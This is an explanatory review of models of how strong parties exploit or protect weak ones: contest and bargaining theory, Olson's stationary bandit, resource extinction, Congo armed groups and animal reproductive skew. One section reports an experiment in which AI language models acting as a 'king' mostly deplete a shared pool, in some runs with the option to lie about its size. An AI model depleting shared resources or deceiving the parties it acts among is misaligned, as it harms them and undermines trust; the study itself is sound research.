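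| Weak party's resources | Weak party ends with (m = 1) | Total output (m = 1) | Weak party ends with (m = 3) | Total output (m = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 50 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 11.4 | 40.8 |
| 10 | 21.6 | 68.4 | 6.9 | 69.2 |
| 1 | 9 | 90 | 1.4 | 94.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 99.0 | 0.04 | 99.9 |

When m is 1, a party with 25 units does as well as an opponent with 75. Each spends 25 on fighting, and they split the remaining 50 equally. A party with fewer than 25 units spends everything on fighting, and the strong party's extra resources then win it a larger share. Even so, a party with 1 percent of the resources ends up with 10 percent of the output.

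The paradox is much weaker when fighting is decisive. When m is 3 and the weak party starts with 1 unit, the strong party spends only about 4.1 on fighting and keeps more than 98 percent of the output. The weak party still gains, ending with about 1.4, but a weak party that starts with 10 or 25 ends with less than it had. As m grows without limit, the strong party needs to spend only slightly more than the weak party's 1 unit, and it keeps the remaining 98.

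Wittenberg suggests that better weapons probably make fighting more decisive. So does the ability to store and move wealth, since a raider can carry off more from a full grain silo than from a field. A society that dislikes inequality may make fighting less decisive by limiting how much the winner can keep.

The two sides may also differ in how effectively they fight. Wittenberg's example is apartheid South Africa, where the law restricted both black South Africans' access to guns and the legal claims they could make on property. If one unit of the strong party's fighting effort is as effective as ten of the weak party's, then with resources of 99 and 1 and m at 1, the weak party gets about 3 instead of 9.

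The weak party's gain also depends on the strong party's output being open to dispute. In the basic model, everything the strong party produces goes into the pool. If walls protected nine tenths of that output, the weak party would again get about 3. The model also leaves out the option of removing the weak party altogether, which might leave the strong party with more in the long run than dividing the output every year.

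### When predation falls

Fighting wastes the most when the two sides are evenly matched. Each arms heavily because the other does, and their efforts cancel out. In the first row of the table, each side gets back what it produced, so neither exploits the other, but they have lost half or three quarters of what they could have made. Wittenberg finds that the loss stays at this level until inequality is large enough for the weaker side to stop producing altogether, then falls as the gap widens.

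A very unequal society may therefore lose little to predation, because the weak party can't do much damage and would not have produced much anyway. This is not a reason to favor such inequality. When m is 1, total output roughly doubles between the first and last rows of the table, while the weak party's income falls from 25 to less than 1.

Wittenberg argues that the worst combination is effective predation with large but not extreme inequality. He suggests this describes some societies emerging from authoritarian rule. In South Africa, he writes, crime became a notable problem for richer people only when poorer people could get weapons, hire lawyers or bribe the police. This account fits the model but doesn't test it, because much else changed in South Africa over the same period.

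Predation also falls when fighting has little effect on the outcome. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (Skaperdas, 1992) shows that two sides may then cooperate without arming, even if no court or police protect what they own. This cannot happen under the formula above, because the smallest effort against an unarmed opponent would win the whole pool. But the formula implies that both sides spend less on fighting as m approaches zero.

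Wittenberg's comparison of a low m to clear and secure property rights is only partly right. Secure property rights would let each side keep what it produced, whereas a very low m splits the pool almost equally, however little one side put into it. The party with 1 unit of resources would get nearly half the pool. A rich party would probably rather fight, if it expected to win, than accept peace on those terms.

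### The range of peaceful bargains

In the contest above, both sides spend resources on fighting even though they could divide the same output without it. James Fearon used this point in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to ask why states ever fight. War destroys things both sides value, so there is normally some division that both would prefer to war.

Powell (1996) sets out the payoffs in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*. Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100, and the winner of a war takes all of it. The strong party wins with probability p. Whoever wins, the strong party loses 5 by fighting and the weak party loses 3. Both sides care only about the average result.

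If p is 0.9, war is worth 90 − 5 = 85 to the strong party and 10 − 3 = 7 to the weak party. Any division that leaves the weak party between 7 and 15 is at least as good as war for both. This range is 8 wide, equal to the total cost of the war they avoid.

| Strong party's chance of winning | Least the weak party would accept | Most the strong party would leave it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47 | 55 |
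| 0.9 | 7 | 15 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |

The minimum is 0 because the weak party can always surrender everything. The maximum is 100 × (1 − p) plus the strong party's cost of fighting. As p approaches 1, the first term approaches 0, leaving only the cost of fighting. A weak party that is certain to lose can keep up to 5, because taking that 5 would cost the strong party just as much.

Where the two settle within the range depends on how they bargain. Powell adds the option of war to Rubinstein's game of alternating offers. He calls a side dissatisfied if it would rather fight than accept what it would get if war were impossible. Suppose the strong party holds 60 of the 100 and has a 0.9 chance of winning a war. War is worth 85 to it, so it is dissatisfied. If both sides know each other's costs and are very patient, the weak party gives up 25, just enough to prevent a war, and keeps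 15. If the strong party already held 88, its threat to fight would not be credible, and the weak party would keep the remaining 12.

Despite its power, the strong party gets only the least it would accept, because war is its outside option. Like the rival offer for Aruna's house, war raises what the strong party gets only up to the value of going to war. This holds only if the weak party can make offers. If the strong party could commit itself to a single final demand, it could push the weak party down to 7.

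The weak party may not know how costly a war would be for its opponent. Suppose the strong party holds half of the 100 and would win with probability 0.99. Its cost of fighting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, and only the strong party knows the figure. If the weak party asks to keep only 1, the strong party always agrees. But the weak party does best by asking to keep 9.5, which gets it about 4.6 on average, after allowing for its own cost of 3 if war comes. This demand leads to war 42.5 percent of the time. A side that is almost certain to lose a war can have good reason to risk one, because the safe settlement leaves it so little.

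Political scientists have long disagreed about whether war is less likely between equals, since neither can expect an easy victory, or when one side is clearly stronger, since the other will give way. Powell reports that the empirical studies contradict one another. Siverson and Tennefoss (1984) found that an even balance was more stable, Moul (1988) found the opposite, and Maoz (1983) found no significant relation.

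In Powell's model, war is least likely when each side already has about what it could expect to get by fighting. A dominant state that holds almost everything may therefore be less dangerous than an equally dominant one that holds only half. This could help explain the mixed evidence if the studies measured power but not how satisfied each side was. Powell applies the same reasoning to lawsuits, with a trial in place of war. A plaintiff with a stronger case has more to gain from a trial, and in the model the chance that the two sides fail to settle rises or stays the same as the case gets stronger.

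Powell takes the costs of war as given, but the contest model may explain some of them. With resources of 99 and 1 and m at 1, fighting leaves the strong party with 81 and the weak party with 9. If neither side armed, they could produce 100, and both would gain from any peaceful division that gave the weak party between 9 and 19. But each side would be tempted to arm once the other had disarmed. A shift in power can also ruin a bargain that both sides want, because the side that grows stronger may later demand more.

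A weak party with no chance of winning can still improve its terms if it can make victory less valuable. Suppose the strong party is certain to win but would lose 5 by fighting, and the weak party could burn 10 of the 100 at stake before it lost. War would then be worth 85 to the strong party instead of 95, so the most it would leave the weak party would rise from 5 to 15. The threat is fairly credible, because a party about to lose everything gives up nothing by burning it. If the strong party could win without losses and prevent the burning, the weak party would be in Cleo's position and have to live on whatever the strong party did not want.

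## When does a strong party protect the people it takes from?

If a strong party takes the whole harvest this year, the weak party has little reason to plant for next year. A strong party that expects to come back may therefore do better by taking less and keeping other robbers away. Olson (1993) built a theory of government on this idea in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. The strong party in his theory is a ruler who can seize whatever he likes and whom no court can overrule.

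### Bandits who settle down

Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. The warlords taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. Yet most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits who robbed a place and moved on. Feng's army defeated a large band of these bandits, led by White Wolf. Olson wondered why people would prefer a thief who stays to one who leaves.

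Mancur Olson argued that roving bandits gain nothing by leaving their victims anything, because the next bandit will take whatever remains. Villagers who expect to lose everything produce very little, and soon there is little to steal. A "stationary bandit", who holds the territory alone, can take a regular share and come back for more. People then know roughly what they will keep, so they work and save. The stationary bandit also has a reason to stop anyone else from robbing or killing them, because they pay his taxes.

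Olson thinks that most governments of large populations began this way and that no large society ever established order by agreement among its members. In a band of a few families, each family gets a large part of the benefit of keeping the peace, but in a society of a million people, someone who helps bears the whole burden of helping and gets about a millionth of the benefit. Olson supports this sweeping claim about history with examples rather than a systematic test.

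Mancur Olson compares the ruler to a rancher who makes sure that his cattle have water and protection, rather than to a wolf that preys on elk. The comparison illustrates well why a strong party might protect those it lives off. But ranchers also send cattle to slaughter, so we can't infer from the comparison how well the weak party will do.

### How much the ruler takes and gives back

Suppose a territory would produce 100 without taxes, but people work less as the tax rate t rises, so that output is 100(1 − t). The ruler collects t × 100(1 − t). A tax of 80 percent brings him 16, the same as a tax of 20 percent, because output falls to 20.

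If the ruler raises t slightly, he gains revenue in proportion to the output he already taxes, 100(1 − t), and loses revenue in proportion to 100t, because people produce less. The gain and the loss balance when t is 0.5. Output is then 50, half of what his subjects could have produced, and the ruler takes 25 and leaves them 25.

A self-interested ruler will choose this rate, so he restrains himself only to take as much as he can. Olson believes the Bourbon kings of France, the Habsburg kings of Spain and eventually the Roman emperors all took this much. A ruler's appetite doesn't set the kind of limit that protected Cleo, because the most expensive things rulers want, as Olson points out, are armies, prestige and more territory.

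The tax rate t also determines how much the ruler spends on public goods, such as roads and public order, which benefit many people at once. If he spends G on them and income is then Y(G), he keeps tY(G) − G. One more unit of spending costs him 1 and brings him t times the resulting rise in income. He therefore stops when the last unit raises income by 1/t, which is 2 at a tax rate of 0.5.

Suppose the ruler takes half of any extra income, and a flood wall would cost him 10 and raise income by 30. He would get 15, so he would build it. A bridge that costs 10 and raises income by 15 would bring him only 7.5, so he wouldn't build it, although he and his subjects together would be 5 better off. The subjects would gain 7.5 from the bridge and could offer him 3 towards it, if they trusted him not to keep the money and build nothing.

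A ruler who is bad at collecting taxes may be a poor protector. If he can collect only a tenth of his subjects' income, he will pay for a project only if it raises their income by at least ten times its cost.

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, compare an autocrat with a majority that governs in its own interest but also earns income in the market. They prove that the majority always transfers less to itself than the autocrat would. If the majority earns a large enough share of market income, it transfers nothing to itself and provides the ideal amount of public goods.

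In the tax example, if those in power earn a share F of market income and keep all the tax revenue, then at tax rate t they receive 100(1 − t) × [t + F(1 − t)] in total. The tax rate that maximizes this total is (1 − 2F)/(2 − 2F) if F is below one half, and zero otherwise.

| Share of market income earned by those in power | Tax rate they prefer | Output | What everyone else keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
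| 0 | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 1/5 | 37.5% | 62.5 | 31.25 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 75 | 37.5 |
| 1/2 | 0% | 100 | 50 |

So a strong party that earns its living in the same economy loses more by discouraging production. But the table's figures are based on everyone paying the same tax rate. If those in power could exempt themselves, and their earnings didn't depend on other people's work, they would again tax everyone else at 50 percent.

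### A ruler who may soon be gone

A ruler who doubts he will be there to collect next year's taxes has less reason to refrain from seizing his subjects' assets. Olson's rule is that he gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it will bring him during his remaining time in power.

Suppose a ruler could seize a mill's machinery and sell it for 100. If he leaves it with the miller, he collects 10 a year in tax, starting now. His discount factor is 0.95, as in the first section's example, and he keeps power from one year to the next with probability q. The tax is worth 10/(1 − 0.95q) to him today.

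| Chance of losing power each year | Value today of taxing the mill | What the ruler does |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | Taxes it |
| 5% | 103 | Taxes it |
| 10% | 69 | Seizes it |
| 50% | 19 | Seizes it |

A ruler with a 10 percent risk of losing power each year can expect about ten years of taxes, and he still seizes the machinery. The damage may start before the seizure, because a miller who sees that the ruler is in danger of losing power has a reason not to build the mill.

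Olson adds that a ruler with a short future also gains by refusing to repay loans and by printing money, and that one with no future becomes a roving bandit again. He therefore thinks subjects have good reason to mean it when they wish their king a long life. The same reasoning may also explain why people have put up with hereditary monarchy, though the king's son is very unlikely to be the best candidate. A king who cares about his heirs has a longer future to protect, and a known successor reduces the danger of a struggle for power when he dies.

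A ruler could promise never to confiscate anything, but nobody could make him keep the promise. Olson says that no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers has ever consistently respected its subjects' property.

### When a secure owner still destroys the herd

Even an owner who is certain to keep a herd forever may have a reason to kill it. Clark (1973), in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, showed that harvesting a slow-growing population to extinction can maximize profit.

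If a herd worth 100 grows by 4 percent a year and money earns 10 percent, the owner can sell each year's growth and receive 4 a year forever, or he can slaughter the whole herd, invest the 100, and receive 10 a year. Keeping the herd alive would cost him 6 a year, however secure his ownership is.

A more patient owner might do the same. A discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to an interest rate of about 5.3 percent, which is still above the herd's growth rate. The herd survives only if the owner will accept a return of 4 percent or less.

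The example assumes the herd grows at the same rate whatever its size. In practice, a smaller herd often grows faster because each animal has more grass. If the growth rate rose to 10 percent as the herd shrank, the owner would then stop selling. The last few animals may also cost more to find than they are worth. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith*, examined a similar result and found it depended on special assumptions about harvesting. With a more standard assumption, even a species with very little capacity to grow should survive.

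Small populations are in greater danger of being harvested to extinction. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, drop the assumption that doubling the harvest doubles its value. In their model, an interest rate above the species' growth potential makes extinction the best choice only if the population starts small. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, considers a species that cannot recover once it falls below some minimum number. If the starting population is small enough, a profit-maximizing owner will harvest it to extinction at any discount rate, however low.

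Unlike cattle, people produce something a ruler can tax every year without reducing their number, so keeping them alive and working probably returns much more than 4 percent. Clark's reasoning applies more directly to what a ruler can strip from a territory and turn into money, such as its forests or its people's savings. If a ruler with an account abroad can earn more by taking these and investing the proceeds than by leaving them alone, a secure hold on power won't protect them.

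### Taking as much as the weak party can survive

Kirk (2025), in *Sustainable Exploitation Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, a preprint revised in 2026, offers a more hopeful result about survival. The weak party in the model cannot leave. In each period, the strong party decides how much to take, and the weak party sees this and chooses how much effort to make. Both choices affect the weak party's condition in the next period. If that condition falls below a certain level, the relationship collapses permanently and the strong party can take nothing more.

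In Kirk's "sustainable exploitation equilibrium", collapse never happens, and no other equilibrium without collapse would make one side better off and the other no worse off. If several equilibria meet these conditions, the strong party gets the one it likes best. The weak party has some influence through its effort. If it does less to maintain its own condition when the strong party takes more, the strong party reaches the point of collapse sooner and has to stop there.

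When unlimited taking would cause collapse, the strong party takes as much as the weak party can lose and still survive.

Kirk's theorem assumes a large penalty for collapse, and the proof that the strong party holds back at all depends on that assumption. Suppose the strong party can gain or lose at most 10 in any period, and every unsafe choice brings at least a 20 percent chance of collapse. A safe choice is worth at least −10 in that period, while an unsafe one is worth at most 10 − 0.2M, where M is the penalty. The safe choice is therefore certain to be better if M is more than 100.

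Kirk's abstract makes a stronger claim, that risking collapse is irrational whenever there is a safe alternative and collapse would destroy future gains. Clark's herd is a counterexample. The owner could safely sell only the growth, and slaughtering the herd destroys future income worth 40, but he does it anyway because it brings him 100 now. The 20 percent risk in the example also matters, because Kirk assumes that the risk from an unsafe choice never falls below some minimum. A strong party that could take a little more at a one-in-a-million risk of collapse might well do so.

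Kirk illustrates the model with a powerful state that extracts concessions from a client state, but writes the equation for the client's political capacity inconsistently. When the two sides work out their best choices, taking an amount x reduces that capacity by h(x), but the limit meant to keep the client from collapsing is calculated as if the reduction were x. If taking 10 destroyed 15 of the client's capacity, the powerful state could stay within the limit and still ruin the client. Using h(x) in the limit could fix the inconsistency, which doesn't affect the general theorem.

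### Armed groups in eastern Congo

Theories about how governments begin are hard to test because governments usually keep the first records. The east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo is an unusual case because the central government has had little control over much of it since the 1990s, and many armed groups, including national army units acting on their own account, have taxed and policed villages there.

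One of these groups, the NDC-R, had 2,377 fighters and administrators in 2017. It controlled 108 villages and taxed 38,480 adults. It took a census in each village, collected a monthly poll tax and punished theft. It also taxed businesses 10 percent of their turnover, a rate it set to compete with the Congolese state's.

In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2018) asked when such groups settle down. Surveyors spent a week in each of 239 villages and, with residents, reconstructed a yearly history of the villages and their 411 mining sites from 1995 to 2013. They compared local specialists' memories with private interviews in six to eight households per village. The data still depend on people's memories of events up to about 20 years earlier.

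The test uses two sudden rises in mineral prices. In 2000, the announcement of Sony's PlayStation 2 helped push the price of coltan, an ore used in electronics, from $90 to $590 a kilogram before it collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006. Coltan is much harder to hide from a tax collector than gold, because a miner produces about 20 kilograms of coltan a day but only 1 to 10 grams of gold. Sánchez de la Sierra compared places with and without each mineral as its US market price changed.

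When coltan became more valuable, armed groups settled at the coltan mines, taxed the output and provided protection. When gold became more valuable, they settled instead in the villages where the miners' families lived and spent the miners' earnings. There they sold work permits, taxed people and food markets, and set up courts and tax offices. This is good evidence that armed groups settle and provide order where they can collect more. But they often arrived violently. In 2000, the share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 in gold areas.

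Whether the villagers gained depended on who ruled them. Sánchez de la Sierra measured their welfare by what they owned, how many married and whether people moved in or out. Households did better under a local militia or a Congolese army unit than with no settled group, but not under groups from outside. A selfish ruler can raise production and take the whole gain. The difference between the groups suggests that how much of the gain villagers keep depends partly on whether their ruler cares about them or needs their support.

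*On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) uses the village data from the price study to test Olson's claim about how long a ruler expects to stay, which that study did not test. It examines the FDLR, an armed group formed by former Rwandan soldiers and militia members who had taken part in the 1994 genocide. The group had weak ties to the Congolese population and a reputation for brutality, so goodwill is unlikely to explain any restraint.

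By 2009 the FDLR controlled nearly all of Basile, a chiefdom about the size of Rhode Island. It ran courts in 94 percent of the villages it held there and a tax administration in 83 percent. In 2007 and 2008 its poll tax brought in about $500 a year per village, six times what it took from these villages by pillage. Then 22,000 Congolese soldiers and 8,000 United Nations troops drove it into a nearby forest. It could no longer collect regular taxes, but the army was too weak to keep it from coming back at night to steal food, cattle and household goods.

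Pillaging by the FDLR rose by 350 percent in the villages it had taxed and did not change in the other villages. A former member of an armed group told the researchers: "Those who prefer to pillage, it is because they know they cannot stay."

Henn and colleagues checked the recorded motives and perpetrators of the attacks and found that neither revenge by the group nor its fight with the army explained the rise. Their evidence fits Olson's theory closely, but it comes from one operation and 18 formerly taxed villages. The large percentage increase also starts from a low base. In the two years before the operation, they recorded FDLR attacks with theft in two of 36 yearly village records, or about 6 percent.

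Villagers described security as effective in only 22 percent of the yearly records for villages under the FDLR, compared with 38 percent elsewhere. The FDLR robbed these villages less when it could tax them, but that does not mean it protected them well.

Partly removing a bandit can therefore be worse for a weak party than leaving him in charge. In a later version of the study, Henn and colleagues report that pillaging did not increase when the state negotiated with rebels instead of attacking them. However, negotiation damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form.

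### A shared pool with a king

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested whether AI language models would preserve a shared resource when one of them could take it all. The experiment adapts a game that Cox, Ostrom and Walker designed for human players. Four copies of the same model share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Whatever remains after each round doubles, up to $120, but the pool is gone for good if less than $12 remains.

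Three of the players, the "peasants", can each take up to $30 a round from the pool. The fourth, the "king", moves last and can take everything left. Each player earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the king leaves.

A selfish king should hold back in this game. If the peasants take $12 each, $84 remains. A king who takes all of it earns $28, and the game ends. If he takes only $24, he earns $8 from that and $15 from the $60 he leaves. The $60 doubles to $120, so he can earn another $23 in the next round, for a total of $276 over twelve rounds. In Clark's terms, this is a herd that can double every round while money earns nothing.

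Borah ran each version of the game five times with each of eleven models. In one version, all four players had equal power. In another, a "boss" moved last but could take no more than $30. In a third, the king could also lie to the peasants about the size of the pool. The table shows how many runs had a pool that lasted all twelve rounds.

| Model | Equal players | Boss with a $30 limit | King with no limit | King who can also lie |
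|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Flash preserved the pool every time under a king with no limit. The Gemini peasants took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in every round, but the king made up for it by doing so in only one of the twelve rounds. With GPT-5, Mistral-Large-3 and Gemma-3-27B, the $30 limit determined whether the pool survived. It always did under a boss, who had the limit, and never did under a king.

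The kings that emptied the pool early hurt themselves as well as the peasants, whereas the destruction that Olson and Clark describe is profitable. Most of these kings could probably have worked out that emptying the pool early would hurt them. Borah gave six of the models a separate written test on whether to take everything at once or sustain the pool, and they chose correctly at least 92 percent of the time.

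When a king held back, it was partly because more rounds were to come. In GPT-4o's runs, the king took about $15 a round until the last round, when it took about $75. It wrote in its reasoning that there was no longer any future pool to preserve. Olson would expect the same of a ruler in his last year.

Five runs per model are too few to detect small differences, and the models date from 2024 to early 2026, so later ones may behave differently. Borah retested two models with neutral labels in place of "king" and "peasant", and their behavior changed little, which suggests that they were not just acting out a familiar story about kings. In Olson's theory, a ruler has a reason to limit his taxes because his subjects respond to high taxes by producing less. The peasants in this game cannot respond that way, because the pool refills without anyone having to work.

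## Do dominant animals pay subordinates to stay?

A dominant animal might let subordinates breed a little so that they stay and help, much as a ruler may tax less than he could so that his subjects keep producing. This might happen in groups where several adults raise young together but one or a few do most of the breeding, an imbalance biologists call reproductive skew. Among meerkats, a small African mongoose, dominant females produce over 80 percent of the pups that survive to independence, according to *Exceptional endocrine profiles characterise the meerkat* (2016). The dominant has more power because it can drive other adults out of the group or kill their young. But it loses a subordinate's help when that subordinate leaves, so a dominant that monopolizes breeding may end up with fewer surviving young than one that shares a little of it.

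### The smallest share that keeps a helper

Sandra Vehrencamp built early models of this trade-off around 1980, and Hudson Reeve and Francis Ratnieks gave the best-known model its usual form in 1993. Clutton-Brock (1998) called the idea "concession" theory, because the dominant concedes some breeding to the subordinate as an incentive to stay. *Power Struggles, Dominance Testing, and Reproductive Skew* (Cant and Johnstone 2000) shows how to derive the size of the incentive.

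Suppose a dominant breeding alone would raise 1 unit of offspring and a subordinate breeding alone would raise x. Together they raise k, and the subordinate's share is p. Natural selection can favour helping relatives, because they carry many of the same genes. The coefficient of relatedness, r, measures how much a relative's offspring count compared with one's own. It is 0 for strangers and, in most animals, 0.5 for full siblings.

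A subordinate that stays gains kp from its own offspring and rk(1 − p) from the dominant's. If it leaves, it gains x from its own and r from the dominant's, since the dominant then raises 1. Staying is just worthwhile when these totals are equal, which gives

p = (x − r(k − 1))/(k(1 − r)).

If x is 0.5 and k is 1.6, a stranger needs 0.5/1.6, or 31 percent, of the breeding to stay. A full sibling needs only 0.2/0.8, or 25 percent, because it also benefits when its help gives the dominant more young. In the next table, k stays at 1.6 and how well the subordinate would do alone varies.

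| Subordinate's output alone (x) | Share a stranger needs | Share a full sibling needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.7 | No offer | No offer |

The incentive is zero when x is below r(k − 1), which is 0.3 for full siblings here. A sibling with such poor prospects elsewhere does best to stay even if it never breeds. A stranger gains nothing from the dominant's young, so it always needs some incentive to stay unless it could raise no young alone.

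The dominant gains by giving the subordinate an incentive to stay only if x is less than k − 1, which is 0.6 here. Above this threshold, the two would raise more offspring in total apart than together, and the dominant does better to let the subordinate leave or to evict it. Relatedness does not affect the threshold.

In this model, a more useful helper doesn't get more offspring. If k rose from 1.6 to 3, a stranger's share would fall from 31 to 17 percent, which is still about 0.5 offspring. The dominant keeps the entire surplus, just like the only player allowed to make offers in human bargaining.

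A subordinate that can fight may get more. If it has a 55 percent chance of killing the dominant and taking over the nest, a fight is worth 0.55 to an unrelated subordinate, against 0.5 for leaving. The dominant then has to concede 34 percent instead of 31, and Reeve and Ratnieks called this extra share a peace incentive. The dominant still keeps 1.05, slightly more than it would raise alone. A full sibling with the same prospects if it left would never gain by such a fight, however good its chances of winning, because it would have to kill a close relative.

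### Restraint and the tug-of-war

The concession model assumes the dominant controls who breeds. In the restraint model, the subordinate controls its own breeding, and the dominant can only tolerate it or evict it. The subordinate can therefore take a share of the breeding up to the point where the dominant would do better by evicting it. *The past, present and future of reproductive skew theory and experiments* (Nonacs and Hager, 2011) gives a formula for this maximum share. With x at 0.5 and k at 1.6, it is 37.5 percent for a stranger and about 44 percent for a full sibling.

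So a stranger could receive anywhere from 31 to 37.5 percent, and both animals would do at least as well together as apart. The concession model puts the share at the bottom of this range and the restraint model puts it at the top. Closer relatives get a smaller share under the concession model, because they will stay for less, and a larger one under the restraint model, because a dominant loses less when a relative breeds.

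In the tug-of-war model, neither the dominant nor the subordinate fully controls how the group's output is divided. Effort spent on getting a larger share reduces the total, as it does in the contest between human parties who can fight or produce. Suppose the two animals are unrelated and the subordinate's effort is a quarter as effective as the dominant's. At equilibrium, the subordinate spends a third of the group's potential output on the struggle, the dominant spends a sixth, and the subordinate gets a third of the remaining half.

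With a potential output of 1.6, the pair would then raise only 0.8, although they could raise 1.5 apart. Unless at least one of them held back, both would do worse together than apart. The model also implies that unrelated animals always waste exactly half their potential output and that a subordinate fights harder the worse it is at fighting. Nonacs and Hager say that these predictions obviously conflict with what biologists see in these groups.

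The predictions depend partly on the assumption that every extra unit of effort is equally effective. Nonacs and Hager replaced this assumption with curves on which a little effort achieves almost nothing. Either animal could then fight harder than the other, and kinship could raise or lower the subordinate's share. They warn that a researcher free to choose the curve could fit the model to any data.

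### Paper wasps

Paper wasps are a good test of the concession model because a nest may have only a few adult females, any of which could in principle breed. Several females often start a nest together in spring, and one of them lays most of the eggs. If she gives the others a share of the breeding to keep them in the nest, unrelated helpers should get a larger share than her sisters.

In *Polistes dominulus*, nearly a third of the females that help to found a nest are unrelated to the dominant, yet the dominant does most of the breeding. In *Unrelated Helpers in a Primitively Eusocial Wasp*, Leadbeater, Carruthers and colleagues (2010) compared these helpers with related ones in the field and found no difference in how much food they collected, how they defended the nest, how aggressive they were or where they stood in line to inherit the nest. Unrelated helpers apparently work as hard as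 related ones, even though they breed little and their work doesn't benefit their kin.

Experiments that changed the group also gave the concession model little support. In one, described by Nonacs and Hager, researchers removed the dominant from nests of the same species. A subordinate took over without a fight and laid as many eggs as its predecessor, whether or not unrelated wasps were present. When researchers removed the brood from some nests in another experiment, subordinates laid more eggs, but aggression did not change.

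Green, Cant and Field (2014), in *Using social parasitism to test reproductive skew models*, used a natural experiment to compare ordinary wasp nests with nests where a wasp of another species had invaded and replaced the dominant. The subordinates in invaded nests are unrelated to the invader, so under the concession model it should have to offer them a larger share of reproduction to stay. The results fitted a tug-of-war model better than the concession model.

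An unrelated helper may stay for the chance to inherit the nest. Nonacs and Hager cite an earlier estimate that this chance was too small to make joining worthwhile for unrelated wasps. But a large field study, *Nest Inheritance Is the Missing Source of Direct Fitness in a Primitively Eusocial Insect* (2011), found that subordinates produced more offspring of their own than females that nested alone, mostly after inheriting. These subordinates did benefit from staying, but largely because the dominant died, and she gave up little while she was alive.

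### Meerkats and banded mongooses

Subordinate female meerkats regularly become pregnant, and dominant females usually respond by driving them out for a time or killing their pups. *Suppressing subordinate reproduction provides benefits to dominants in cooperative societies of meerkats* (2014) describes an experiment on how subordinate breeding harms the dominant. In six wild groups, researchers gave contraceptive injections to all 35 subordinate females over 180 days old. In six other groups, they injected 38 subordinate females with salt water instead.

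Dominants in the contraceptive groups were less aggressive, evicted subordinates less often, gained more weight and had heavier pups. The experiment did not test whether subordinates need some breeding to persuade them to stay, but dominants that respond to subordinates' pregnancies with eviction and infanticide do not seem to be offering breeding as an incentive. Field data also conflict with the concession model, under which subordinates with better prospects elsewhere should get more of the breeding. In a study that Nonacs and Hager summarize, older subordinate meerkats got less, although they probably had better prospects.

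Dominants might evict subordinates to save food or to prevent them from breeding. *Increased food availability raises eviction rate in a cooperative breeding mammal* (2017) tested this by giving extra food to dominant females. They evicted more subordinates, whereas they should have evicted fewer if the aim were to save food. Hungry dominants may tolerate subordinates partly because they lack the energy to drive them out. In that case, a subordinate's safety depends on how hard it is to remove as well as on how useful its help is.

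Banded mongooses are a better test of the restraint model, because subordinate females breed regularly and evictions are common. They live in groups of about 20 adults, and *Reproductive competition triggers mass eviction in cooperative banded mongooses* (2016) reports that as many as 26 animals have been evicted at once. Evictions involve attacks that last several days and leave some victims limping or bleeding. Some evicted animals are allowed back within a week, while others never return.

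*Reproductive control via eviction (but not the threat of eviction)* (2010) used long-term records of behaviour and parentage to test whether the danger of eviction makes subordinates breed less. Dominant females lost offspring when subordinates bred, and they controlled this breeding through mass evictions. The threat of eviction had little effect, as the researchers found no sign that subordinates held back beforehand to avoid it.

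One likely explanation is the number of subordinates. If ten females might all be evicted together, one that gives up breeding loses the offspring she would have had but only slightly reduces the group's risk. Threats should work better between two animals or in a strict ranking, where an animal's own behaviour determines whether it is attacked. In some fish, group members are ranked by size, and a subordinate limits its growth so that the fish immediately above it does not evict it.

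### What many tests together show

Nonacs and Hager reviewed tests on insects, birds, fish and mammals. Within populations, they counted 45 measured links between skew or aggression and either kinship or signs of competitive strength, and 34 were not statistically significant. Of the 27 links between skew and kinship, 21 were not significant. Three of the four studies that estimated what subordinates could gain by leaving found that a subordinate's share of breeding was often too small to make staying worthwhile.

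They conclude that animals do not generally adjust their shares to the kinship and competitive strength of their companions. Counting insignificant results can overstate the case for this conclusion, because a small study may miss a real but modest effect. Still, if dominants were giving each subordinate the smallest share it would accept, studies should probably have found an effect of kinship more often.

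The concession model does better in comparisons between populations and species. In 16 of 17 species of ants, bees and wasps, breeding was at least as unequal in mother-daughter groups as in groups of same-generation females, which are usually less closely related to the young they raise. *Age‐ and sex‐dependent variation in relatedness corresponds to reproductive skew* (2021) reports a similar pattern in cichlid fish. Helpers produce 41 to 56 percent of the young in *Julidochromis ornatus*, where group members are mostly not close kin, but only 2.5 to 19 percent in *Neolamprologus pulcher*, where kinship is mixed. Such species also differ in many other ways, so the pattern supports the model but doesn't establish that concessions cause the differences in breeding.

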